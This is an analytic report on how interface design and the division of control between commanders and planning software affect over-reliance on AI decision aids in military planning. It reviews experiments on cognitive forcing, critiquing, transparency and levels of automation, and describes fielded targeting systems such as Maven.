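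Good results in familiar conditions also hide poor checking. When the aid is right 90% of the time, the trusting officer scores 0.91, and one who accepts everything scores 0.90. A commander who looked only at results could watch both for months without noticing that one never checked. The Patriot force was in a similar position after 1991, when apparent success gave it little reason to examine how its crews would handle a false classification.

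Telling officers to be more suspicious in general raises both r and d. If both rise by the same amount, the team succeeds more often only when p is lower than g, meaning the aid is right less often than the officer's own replacement works. When p is higher than g, the added suspicion makes the team succeed less often, so the officer has to learn to tell right advice from wrong.

The model treats d as fixed, but Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's results suggest that people become worse at catching wrong recommendations when most recommendations are right, so the officer may be least alert just as conditions change. The model also ignores the time she spends checking, and it counts a plan that loses a few trucks and a plan that loses a battalion as equal failures.

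Most importantly, it assumes that the officer plans as well in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones. If unfamiliar conditions also cut her chance of making a working plan from 70% to 50%, the trusting officer succeeds about 65% of the time with the 60% aid and 50% without it. The human crews in DASH-3, who also faced unfamiliar problems, did about as badly as the officer without the aid. Unfamiliar conditions are therefore a reason to distrust the aid only if they reduce its performance more than the person's, and a commander may have little evidence about either effect.

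## Which interface designs reduce over-reliance, and at what cost?

An interface can make people more likely to catch wrong advice. In the clearest experiments, fewer people followed a wrong suggestion when they had to think for themselves before seeing it. Thinking first took longer when they were in a hurry, and it may have made them reject some good advice. Displays that describe a situation without recommending an action also seem to do less harm when they are wrong. Explanations help mainly when people can check them quickly.

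Many experiments report only how much wrong advice people catch with a design, and not how much right advice they reject.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that pushes people to think about a decision before making it. For example, planning software could hide its generated plans until the commander has drawn her own.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. In one forcing design, they answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and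 an explanation immediately.

The experimenters made the AI pick the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. For those meals, the results were as follows.

| Design | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |

The forcing designs reduced the harm, but people with no AI still did much better on these meals. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

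Over all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. From these averages, we can estimate that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. The drop is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real and stays the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 80% of the time. A commander might still want forcing, because accepting a disastrous plan can do far more harm than rejecting a good one.

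Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked and trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. User trials that rely on questionnaires may therefore mislead, because soldiers could give the highest ratings to the screen that makes them check least.

The drawbacks of reducing over-reliance depend on time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which online workers solved logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to imaginary aliens. In the second, which had 316 participants, some saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it. Over-reliance meant following a recommendation that was wrong or only second best.

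| Condition | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer, advice first | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| Timer, own answer first | 55 | 44% | 76% |
| No timer, advice first | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79 | 36% | 79% |

With a timer, answering before seeing the machine's advice significantly reduced over-reliance but took about a third longer. Accuracy was similar, so in 20 minutes people who saw the advice first would earn roughly 30% more points. That speed matters more to an air battle manager with a queue of targets than to a brigade commander who makes one large choice and has to live with the consequences.

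Without a timer, none of the differences between the two designs was statistically significant. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar puzzles may have made everyone think carefully anyway, so forcing them to do so would have had little further effect.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which is mainly about manipulation in conversations with AI, reports in a review of earlier work that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Who Does What?*, a review of language models' roles in decisions, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. Deciding first doesn't stop a suggestion from influencing people either. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved towards the AI's estimate even when this made their answers worse.

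*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles using a planning aid. In it, 214 online workers received AI-written drafts, each with the plan, or list of steps, behind it. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. After seeing the plan but before judging the result, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

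People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who faced no questions. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, found that people who looked for assumptions were less likely to give accurate feedback than those who faced no questions. Ghosh and colleagues describe this result as consistent with the first, although it points the other way, so one of the analyses may contain a labelling error. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment is a poor basis for adding such questions to a planning screen.

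### Software that checks the person's plan

A critiquing system looks for faults in a plan that a person has made. The commander would draw the southern crossing on screen, and the software might mark the bridge in red and display the message "Fuel trucks and tanks both need the bridge at 0700." She could then fix the plan or dismiss the warning.

In an introduction to critiquing systems, DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, explains that these systems can work with limited knowledge. A program can contain the rule that two columns can't use one bridge at once without being able to plan a river crossing. The centre recommends critiquing systems for open-ended problems and for users who are unwilling to give up the decision. DARPA described senior officers as unwilling in this way when it planned Deep Green.

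The best evidence comes from hospital laboratories. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared medical technologists who identified antibodies in blood using a critiquing program with others who had no decision support. The group with the program made fewer wrong diagnoses across four cases, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. The participants were professionals doing their own kind of work. But because the comparison group had no help, the study doesn't show whether criticism is better than a recommendation.

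Developers have built programs that criticise courses of action too. SRI International's abstract for *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT* (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, 2003) describes one called SHAKEN, which drew its criticisms from stored expert knowledge. Domain experts tested it, but it was a demonstration and not ready for operational use. ICCES, the system that linked CADET to a sketching program, also had "critiquing" in its name. The officers' experiment compared the whole system with planning by hand, so it can't show what the criticism contributed.

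A critic can cause harm when it misses a fault, because people may take the lack of a warning as approval. Suppose a staff working alone finds 50% of the faults in its plans. It then gets a critic that flags 80% of them, and trusts the critic so much that it finds only 10% of the faults the critic misses. The share of all faults that nobody catches falls from 50% to 18%, but for the kinds of fault the critic has no rule for, it rises from 50% to 90%. For example, if nobody has entered the soft southern bank as data, the staff is more likely to send tanks across it with the critic than without it.

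The screen could reduce this risk by listing what the critic did not check, such as "Bank strength: no data". This seems sensible, but apparently no published study has tested whether it keeps a staff looking for problems.

False warnings are the opposite problem. In one part of the sepsis experiment, physicians saw an AI's list of treatments to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues report that the list had little effect overall, but when it wrongly warned against good treatments, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The list was not a response to the physician's choice, so the AI was not a true critic. The result still suggests that a mistaken warning can deter an experienced person from choosing a good plan.

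### Describing the situation without recommending an action

A status display shows the situation, such as ice forming on an aircraft's tail, while a command display shows what to do about it, such as how to set the flaps.

Sarter and Schroeder compared status and command displays in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). They had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than those without one, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

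Crocoll and Coury found a similar pattern in 1990 in a simulated air defence task. Results from the "sensor to shooter" experiment described earlier were also similar, at least for its more reliable aids. Because the samples were small, the three experiments together are more convincing than any one of them.

The drawback of a status display is that the user has to work out the response. Pilots train for icing and can often recall what to do. A brigade commander may see that the northern site is in view of the hill and the southern bank is soft, but she still has to make a plan. If she is short of time, her plan may be worse than the one the software would have produced.

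The effect of a status display also depends on which facts the designer emphasises, as with the red runway warnings in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The missile symbol on the Patriot crew's screen was not an order to fire either, yet the crew acted on it. Removing the recommendation does little good if the display presents a guess as a fact and doctrine already prescribes the crew's response.

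### Showing reasons and uncertainty

Another approach keeps the recommendation and shows how the software reached it. US Army researchers call this agent transparency. In their scheme, a display can show what the software intends to do, why, and what it expects to happen, including how sure it is.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the scheme in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Volunteers played an operator commanding several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three out of eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the recommendation wrong. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency.

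The more the display revealed, the better the operators performed and the more they trusted the software. Their workload and response times did not increase. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that performance improved similarly with two related Army interfaces and that users' trust matched the software's reliability more closely. These results are encouraging, but DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, counted only five experiments that had varied the level of transparency.

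More information doesn't always help. In a related US experiment, operators who could see the software's reasoning were less complacent, but complacency returned and performance fell when the display added ambiguous information. In a second experiment, where operators knew more about their surroundings, seeing the reasoning made little difference.

Research outside the military is also less favourable to explanations. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Language models may add to the problem because they can write fluent reasons for almost anything. *Who Does What?* reviews work by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that explanations led users to overestimate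 the accuracy of a model's answers.

Ease of checking may explain why transparency worked for Mercado's operators. They had the commander's intent in front of them and could compare the software's reasons with it. Similarly, "The southern bank will bear tanks, according to the engineers' survey at 0930" is a useful explanation if the commander can open the survey with one click, while "This plan balances tempo and protection" gives her nothing to check.

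Evidence is mixed on whether displaying the software's confidence helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), confidence levels helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, although they still tended to follow some wrong advice. Visual explanations helped only slightly. In the meal experiment, a note giving the AI's confidence when it was unsure worked no better than an explanation alone. A confidence figure can only help if it is lower when the advice is wrong. Planning software that doesn't represent soft ground can be 95% confident in a plan that sends tanks across it.

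### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which software helps a person choose without recommending an option. The software may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The person then picks an option to examine, and the software lists the evidence for and against it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives a medical example in which a screen shows several plausible diagnoses of a skin lesion, each with the signs that support or contradict it.

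For the southern crossing, the screen might list the woods that hide the approach as an advantage and the soft bank as a disadvantage. The commander could also ask for the advantages and disadvantages of the northern crossing, or of a plan she has drawn herself.

Two tests of evaluative AI had conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes two experiments that compared it with ordinary recommendations and with explanations alone. Compared with recommendations, evaluative AI made decisions more accurate and reduced over-reliance without slowing people down, but people rejected good advice slightly more often.

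They also focused more on the evidence they saw than on their own background knowledge. This may help someone who knows little about the subject, but it could hinder an experienced commander, who may have knowledge the software lacks, such as how tanks behave on wet ground.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) added a group without AI and a group that received both a recommendation and evidence. It found no significant improvement in decisions, and participants made little use of the evidence, perhaps partly because they saw it only if they asked for it. Miller wants the person to control what to look at, but that control also lets them ignore the evidence.

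### Few of the participants were soldiers

The evidence for cognitive forcing comes largely from online workers. The icing experiment used pilots, and the critiquing experiment used medical technologists. Neither test of evaluative AI involved military decisions. The transparency experiments used military scenarios and involved Army researchers, but the volunteers who played operators had not spent years learning when to distrust a report.

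The naval teams that tried the TADMUS display were military experts, but that experiment didn't test what they would do if the display was wrong.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups did an aircraft identification task like the one in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. The cadets seemed somewhat better at judging when to rely on AI, which suggests that results from online workers may not carry over exactly to officers. The experiment varied the adviser and not the display, so it doesn't show which screen officers should have.

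### A redesigned screen for the river crossing

Suppose the brigade's planning aid generates the three plans scored earlier: A (north under smoke), B (south behind a diversion) and C (wait for the enemy's reserve to move). The original screen opens with A highlighted at the top of a ranked list. A total score, a paragraph praising the plan and an "Approve" button appear beside it. A small map shows the whole area.

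The table gives five changes and the evidence behind each. Nobody has tested them together, so their combined effect and workload are unknown.

| Original screen | Redesigned screen | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the generated plans at once | Opens on a map without plans; the commander draws her main attack, including where the tanks leave the road, and states its purpose | Buçinca and colleagues and Swaroop and colleagues found less over-reliance; some airline pilots who drew routes noticed risks that others missed |
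| Does not comment on her plan | Marks faults in her plan and lists what it could not check | Guerlain and colleagues found fewer errors with a critic; the list of unchecked items is untested |
| Recommends A | Shows the state of the banks, the bridge and the enemy's reserve, then A, B and C with no recommendation | Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information |
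| Gives a paragraph in favour of A | Lists evidence for and against every plan, including hers, without a click | *From Evidence to Decision* found better decisions; people made little use of evidence they had to request in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* |
| Presents estimates as facts | Gives the source and age of each important fact, with a link to the report | Mercado's operators did better with more transparency; *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations help when checking is easy |

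The commander first draws a southern crossing, down to the point where the tanks will leave the road. The critic marks a clash between the fuel trucks and the tanks at the bridge. Below that, it lists "Bank strength at this point: not surveyed", so she sends an engineer to look.

She then opens the other plans. B is close to hers, but it puts the crossing 400 metres farther south. The evidence for B includes an engineers' survey from 0930 that found firm ground there. The points against it include a longer approach and its reliance on a single report, now three hours old, that the enemy's reserve is in the north. If the reserve has moved south, the diversion may fail. She can open the survey and the report from the same screen and order a new reconnaissance before she chooses.

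If the commander takes 15 minutes to draw her own plan, she uses about 6% of the four hours the staff has for analysis, comparison, approval and orders. The software can generate its plans in the meantime, so the delay is shorter than 15 minutes. Checking the evidence for four plans will take longer, and she may reject a good generated plan because it differs from her own.

The commander does not have to answer questions about hidden assumptions, because the results from Ghosh and colleagues are too contradictory to justify the extra work. In an emergency, such as when enemy shelling leaves her five minutes to choose another crossing, she can skip the drawing step and open the three plans immediately. The unchecked items and the age of each report stay on the screen, since she will have no time to search for them.

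## How does the interface divide control between commander and software?

The commander approves the final plan on both versions of the river-crossing screen, but the software plays a much larger part in the decision on the original version. Researchers have built several scales to describe how people and computers share such work, but the best-known ones do not reliably distinguish drawing a plan from choosing one.

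### Ten levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a scale that runs from no help from the computer to full autonomy. The table lists its ten levels in their usual form, with invented examples from the river.

| Level | What the computer does | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The staff plan on a paper map |
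| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Lists every possible crossing |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Shows plans A, B and C |
| 4 | Suggests one | Shows only B |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Sends B to the battalions when the commander agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Sends B in ten minutes unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Sends B and tells her |
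| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Sends B and tells her if she enquires |
| 9 | Acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person | Sends B and may tell her |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Runs the crossing alone |

Most interfaces that present options are at level 3 or 4. FOX-GA is at level 3 because it offers a short list. It couldn't work at level 2, because a complete set of options would contain billions of plans. COA-GPT is at level 5 because it starts the simulated battle once the user approves its plan.

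Sketch-based planning is harder to assign to a level. CADET turns an officer's concept into one detailed plan, which looks like level 4. A language model that writes a single plan from a mission statement also looks like level 4, but it chose the southern crossing itself, while the officer made that choice with CADET. CADET could instead be rated level 1 for the choice of crossing and level 4 for the artillery tasks, but then the program no longer has a single level.

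Cummings and Bruni (2009) explain in *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making* that the scale mainly describes who has authority over the final decision. It deals only indirectly with who produces the solutions, and it has no level at which a person and a computer build or change a solution together.

### Grading each function separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each function has its own level of automation, so a system can be highly automated in one and manual in another.

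| Function | CADET (sketch-based) | FOX-GA (option presentation) |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Low: people enter the data | Low: people enter the data |
| Analysing it | High: the program works out movement, losses and supplies | High: the program simulates each plan against six enemy plans |
| Deciding | Low for the main idea, high for supporting tasks | High for inventing plans, low for choosing one |
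| Acting | Low: the staff issue the order | Low: the staff issue the order |

This is an improvement because it shows that the two programs differ mainly in how they divide decision-making. But both entries in that row need two parts, since decision-making includes both inventing options and choosing one.

Cummings and Bruni divide control into three roles. The moderator keeps the process moving, the generator produces possible solutions, and the decider makes the final choice and can veto. They grade each role from 2, when the person does it alone, to −2, when the software does. An operator who picks every point on a route while the computer checks fuel and restricted zones scores (2, 1, 2) for moderator, generator and decider. If the computer produced whole routes unaided and the operator still chose among them at her own pace, the generator score would fall to −2.

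CADET is hard to classify even here. An officer enters at most 20 tasks, and the finished plan can have 500 actions. The software generates at least 96% of the actions in a plan that size, but the officer's tasks determine nearly everything about where the brigade crosses. The grade for the generator depends on whether the number of actions or their effect seems more important.

### Whoever writes the menu

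A commander who picks from a list can pick only what is on it. Suppose she would rank three river-crossing plans B, A, C if she saw them all. The software drops B because it has no data on the southern bank, so she chooses freely between A and C and picks A, her second choice.

The software can have the same effect without removing any plans. If plan B is ninth on the list and the commander has time to read only four, she won't see it. If the software has already prepared orders for plan A and replacing them takes extra work, A becomes the default. Some of the airline pilots in the storm experiment treated the computer's route as the default and would give it up only for a route without faults.

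Political scientists call this agenda-setting and have studied it in committees whose chair decides which proposals reach a vote. The chair's power depends on what happens if the members reject everything. If the fallback is bad, the members will accept a proposal they don't much like.

A commander who rejects every generated plan has to make her own, so a "reject all" button gives her only as much control as her time and staff allow. Suppose that with four hours left, her own plan would be worth 7 out of 10 and the best generated plan is worth 6. She rejects the list. With ten minutes left, her own plan would be worth only 3, so she would accept a generated plan worth 4. The software then has more influence over what the brigade does, even though its best plan is worse.

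A list of machine-generated plans can also widen the commander's choice by including one she wouldn't have thought of, such as a night crossing in the north. She may also notice some omissions herself. The lack of any southern crossing would be obvious if she had looked at the map, but she might easily miss that none of the plans uses deception.

### The comparison with a human staff

One reply is that staffs have always selected the commander's options. Officers discard ideas over the map, choose which courses of action (COAs) to brief and decide the order. Schmitt's unwritten rule of putting the preferred COA in the middle is a way for a junior officer to steer the commander's choice. If selecting the options means holding part of the decision, commanders have always shared their decisions with staff officers.

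The reply is correct that the practice is normal, and that a list written by people doesn't prove the commander chose freely. But the comparison is weaker once the commander asks questions. She can ask a staff officer why there is no northern crossing, and he may mention a doubt about the road that nobody wrote down. A program that searches by score can report only what it calculated. Its answer could be better in one respect if the developer has built it to store every plan it rejects and rerun the northern crossing on request, since a tired officer may not remember what he dismissed.

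A staff officer is also accountable for the plans he leaves out. If he hides one because it would mean more work for him, the commander can reprimand or replace him. She can also learn his biases over time, such as being too cautious about crossing rivers. She can't discipline a program, and its developers may never hear about the battle. But accountability doesn't guarantee a fair list, since an officer who fears for his career may leave out a plan his commander would dislike.

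The largest difference between human staffs and software is that a software fault is repeated wherever the program is used. Suppose 20 brigades each plan a crossing, and each human staff has a 10% chance of leaving out the best plan. On average, two staffs will leave it out, and if their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 will is practically zero. If all 20 brigades instead use one program, with a 10% chance of containing a fault that removes the best plan, the average is still two, but there is a 90% chance that no brigade loses the plan and a 10% chance that all of them do. An army can often make up for two bad crossings, but hardly for 20.

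Human staffs attend the same schools and read the same manuals, so they are not fully independent, and the contrast with shared software is smaller than it appears. Shared software is also easier to repair, since one correction restores a missing plan for every brigade, provided someone notices that it is missing.

### Experiments that changed who generates the options

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had thirty people do a fast-changing control task on a computer. They varied how the person and the computer divided the work of generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They also made the automation fail several times.

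Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. When the computer selected the option, people had less work and understood the situation better, but the overall result was only slightly better. Automating execution helped most in normal conditions.

The finding on joint generation is a reason for caution about any design in which the commander and the software both produce plans for the same decision. One plausible reason for the result is that people spent time comparing their own ideas with the computer's, which would hurt performance in a task of rapid, repeated choices. A brigade staff has hours, so the comparison might be worth the time there, but the experiment can't show that.

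Cummings and Bruni studied a task closer to military planning, in which the user matches Tomahawk cruise missiles aboard ships and submarines to a set of missions. They built three interfaces and tested them with 20 US Navy personnel who would use such a tool in their work. The user controlled the pace and made the final decision in all three.

| Interface | What the user did | What the software did | Overall performance |
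|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matched missiles to missions by hand | Sorted the data and flagged incompatible pairs | No significant difference from 2 |
| 2 | Chose and ranked search criteria and edited the result, or worked by hand | Searched for a full set of matches | No significant difference from 1 |
| 3 | Chose from a shorter list of criteria and explored the result | Generated the matches and showed them as graphics | Significantly worse than both |

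Cummings and Bruni attribute the poor results with interface 3 to the software's larger role in generating the solution, since the other two roles stayed the same. But interface 3 also replaced the tables of raw data with graphics, and users might have struggled just as much with a graphical display of their own matches. Cummings and Bruni acknowledge that visual design and trust could have affected the results. A fairer test would keep the same display and change only how much of the search the user controls.

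With only 20 users, the lack of a significant difference between interfaces 1 and 2 is also weak evidence that they were equally good. Cummings and Bruni (2010) compared three interfaces for a similar task and concluded, more cautiously, that across several measures no division of control between person and planner was clearly the best. They recommend weighing workload against mission performance and other goals for each system.

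### Proposals from either side

In mixed-initiative planning, the person and the software can each propose or change part of a plan. At the river, the commander might draw the southern crossing, and the software might propose starting the diversion an hour earlier. She rejects that and moves the artillery instead. The software then shows that the guns can't reach the hill from their new position and suggests one within range.

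The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Distributed Episodic Exploratory Planning (DEEP)* (2012) describes a prototype that finds past situations similar to the current one and adapts the plans commanders used in them. The suggestions go into a shared workspace, where the commander can view and change them. The developers also explored programs that would criticise and adapt the retrieved plans.

DEEP's options depend on the past plans in its memory, so it can't offer a kind of operation that nobody has recorded. In 2009, the laboratory cut back the project's aims because it had underestimated the research needed and how hard it would be to obtain past cases, military expertise and links to simulators. The team turned to replays of the strategy game StarCraft for cases.

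An experiment with uncrewed vehicles gives some support for sharing the initiative between people and software. Cummings, How and colleagues had people set goals for automated planners during a mission to search for, track and neutralise targets. Human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, but it did not significantly help with tasks that needed precise, rapid calculation.

This seems to conflict with Endsley and Kaber's finding on joint generation. One difference is that the people guiding the vehicles set the goals and the planners worked out the assignments, so they weren't producing competing answers to the same question. Mixed-initiative planning may work better when people and software each contribute something the other can't, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

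### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed an alternative called delegation, which borrows the playbook from team sports. A play is a named, prepared pattern of coordinated action. A coach calls the play, and the players, who already know their parts, adjust the details to the other team.

At the river, the commander might call "Northern diversion" and require it to use one battalion, start no earlier than 0430 and keep everyone on the near bank. The software fills in routes, smoke and artillery within those limits. If no version of the play meets the limits, the software reports the conflict, and she changes a limit or calls another play. She can delegate more by calling the play with no limits, or less by drawing the battalion's route herself.

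In playbook delegation, the commander chooses the main idea, as in sketching, but picks it from a list, as with machine-generated options. Someone else has written the plays in advance, so officers can read, rehearse and argue about them weeks before a battle, which they can't do with generated options. However, a new situation may have no suitable play, and an enemy who has seen a play before may recognise it.

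*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (2005), by Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues, reports tests in a simulated game of capture the flag. People supervising up to eight robots did better when they could mix plays with direct control than when they had only one, though mixing them took slightly more work. This result supports keeping both methods available, but the game's plays were far simpler than a brigade diversion.

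Developers sometimes let the software choose the play instead of the person. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale of eight named levels for teams of people and automated systems. At the "play delegation" level, the person sets goals and constraints, and the software picks a play, then waits for a possible veto before carrying it out. A product advertised as having a playbook may therefore not let the commander choose the play.

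### Approval, veto and the clock

Control also depends on what happens when the commander doesn't respond. If the software needs her approval, the plan doesn't go ahead, but if she has a limited time to veto it, the plan goes ahead when that time runs out.

Suppose a commander is too busy to answer 100 requests over a campaign, and 90 of the plans were good. If the software must wait for her approval, the 90 good plans are delayed and the ten bad ones do no harm. If it can proceed unless she vetoes a plan, all 100 go ahead on time. Requiring approval is the better rule if a bad plan does more than nine times as much harm as a delay. That is likely for a river crossing, where a bad plan can lose a battalion, but less likely for defense against an incoming missile, where a delay may be fatal.

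A control's label can obscure whether the software needs approval to act. Van Tuijn and colleagues designed an interface for supervising uncrewed boats with a mode called "human-approved execution" for sensitive actions. In this mode, the software acts when the person approves or when a visible countdown ends, so no response counts as approval. Users can also lock critical tasks to this mode before a mission. To require a commander's explicit approval, the software would have to take no action if the countdown ended without a response.

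The researchers showed interfaces for two of their levels of automation to two naval experts, then showed a mixed version to two more. The experts preferred different levels for different stages of a decision, with more automation for gathering and interpreting information than for choosing an action. Four people's opinions are useful for improving a design, but they don't show which version leads to better decisions.

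The Patriot missile system shows how much the diagnosis of an accident depends on whether the operator vetoes or approves firing. Cummings and Bruni say the operator has about 15 seconds to veto before the system fires, and they blame that short window for the 2003 deaths. They suggest that only a person should be able to make the final decision. But the crew who shot down the Tornado had longer than that and chose to fire, so requiring approval would have changed nothing in their case.

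*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) argues that control depends on who decides, when they decide and how long they have. Drawing on earlier research and expert workshops, it recommends planning in advance when a person should step in. For the crossing, the staff could schedule a decision for 0300, when the scouts report on the enemy's reserve, instead of expecting the commander to interrupt the software at the right moment.

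A commander's approval is only a formality if she doesn't have time to check the plan. If she has 30 seconds to decide but needs two minutes to open and read the engineers' survey, she can't check whether the riverbank is too soft, so pressing "Approve" only records her consent. Trainers could test for this by including bad plans and seeing whether officers reject them more often than good ones.

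Time pressure can also change how much work people hand over to software. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people, mostly students, match missiles to missions by hand or with an automated search. Each had five minutes. In one of their two sessions, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities.

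The change of orders doubled the odds that participants would use the automated search more (95% interval 1.16 to 3.42 times). Performance did not differ significantly between the sessions. Giving the software more work may therefore have helped people keep up, although 16 participants are too few to rule out a moderate drop in performance. The participant who did best under pressure ran the search after the new orders arrived, then reassigned two missiles by hand.

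Several others said afterwards that they should have used the search then but were under too much pressure to think of it. Some had refused to use it at all because the experimenters had told them its solutions were probably not the best possible. A function that runs only when the user calls it leaves her in control, but she may forget to call it when it would help her most.

### Taking over when the aid fails

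A commander who may reject the software's plan also needs people who can make another. Endsley and Kaber found that taking people out of the execution of a task helped most in normal conditions but made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed. Their experiment measured recovery within a short session, so the difficulty probably came more from being out of touch with the task than from a gradual loss of skill.

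Civil aviation offers evidence on how automation affects skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still fly well by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or working out the next navigation step. Planning is also mental work, so the result is a reason for concern. However, the study did not follow the same pilots over time, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

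Patriot's control officers also lost some of their skills, but because of narrow training rather than automation alone. Nobody appears to have measured whether officers who use a planning aid for months become worse at planning without it.

If relying on software weakens planning skills, sketching plans and choosing among generated ones would probably weaken different skills. An officer who sketches her plans still practises devising courses of action, but gets little practice at working out fuel, routes and timing. An officer who chooses among generated plans may lose practice at both. An army could test this by randomly assigning staffs to plan by hand, sketch plans or choose among generated options for six months. It could then take the software away, have each staff write a plan, and have judges grade the plans without knowing who wrote them.

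If the software fails, even a well-practised staff may not have time to do the same analysis themselves. By a rough estimate, a detailed matrix takes 16 person-hours, or about four hours for four officers. With only one hour left, they would have to take shortcuts. If the army had cut the planning staff to two officers because the software was so fast, the full analysis would take them eight hours.

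## What do command systems in use offer commanders, and what do the rules require?

The US military uses software that recommends targets and ways to strike them, and it has paid for software that drafts whole plans. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons covers little of this software, but under the law of armed conflict, the people who plan and approve an attack must check the target whatever software they use.

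### Targets, orders and plans

Public information about four systems is uneven, and some of it comes from suppliers or unnamed officers.

| System | Status | What it offers the user | Who approves | Published evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | In use across US forces; NATO bought a version in 2025 | Maps, combined intelligence, possible targets and ways to strike them | Officers, according to the Pentagon and the supplier | A few figures from 2024 on accuracy and staffing |
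| Thunderforge | Contract awarded in March 2025; pilot at two US commands | Draft plans and orders, automated wargames | Human planners and commanders | A supplier's claim about speed |
| Next Generation Command and Control (US Army) | Prototype with Army divisions in 2025 | Shared maps and data, applications for artillery and other functions | Officers | A leaked memo on the security of an early version |
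| Gospel and Lavender (Israel) | Used in the Gaza war from 2023 | Buildings and people recommended as targets | Intelligence officers and commanders | Unnamed officers' account of an internal check |

Maven began in 2017 as an experiment in searching drone footage. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) describes it as a government-owned platform that the company Palantir develops. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), users can identify targets, weigh responses and track the results without switching systems. In a demonstration described in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), a Pentagon official turned an observed threat into a targeting task, and Maven assessed the available forces and presented a commander with options.

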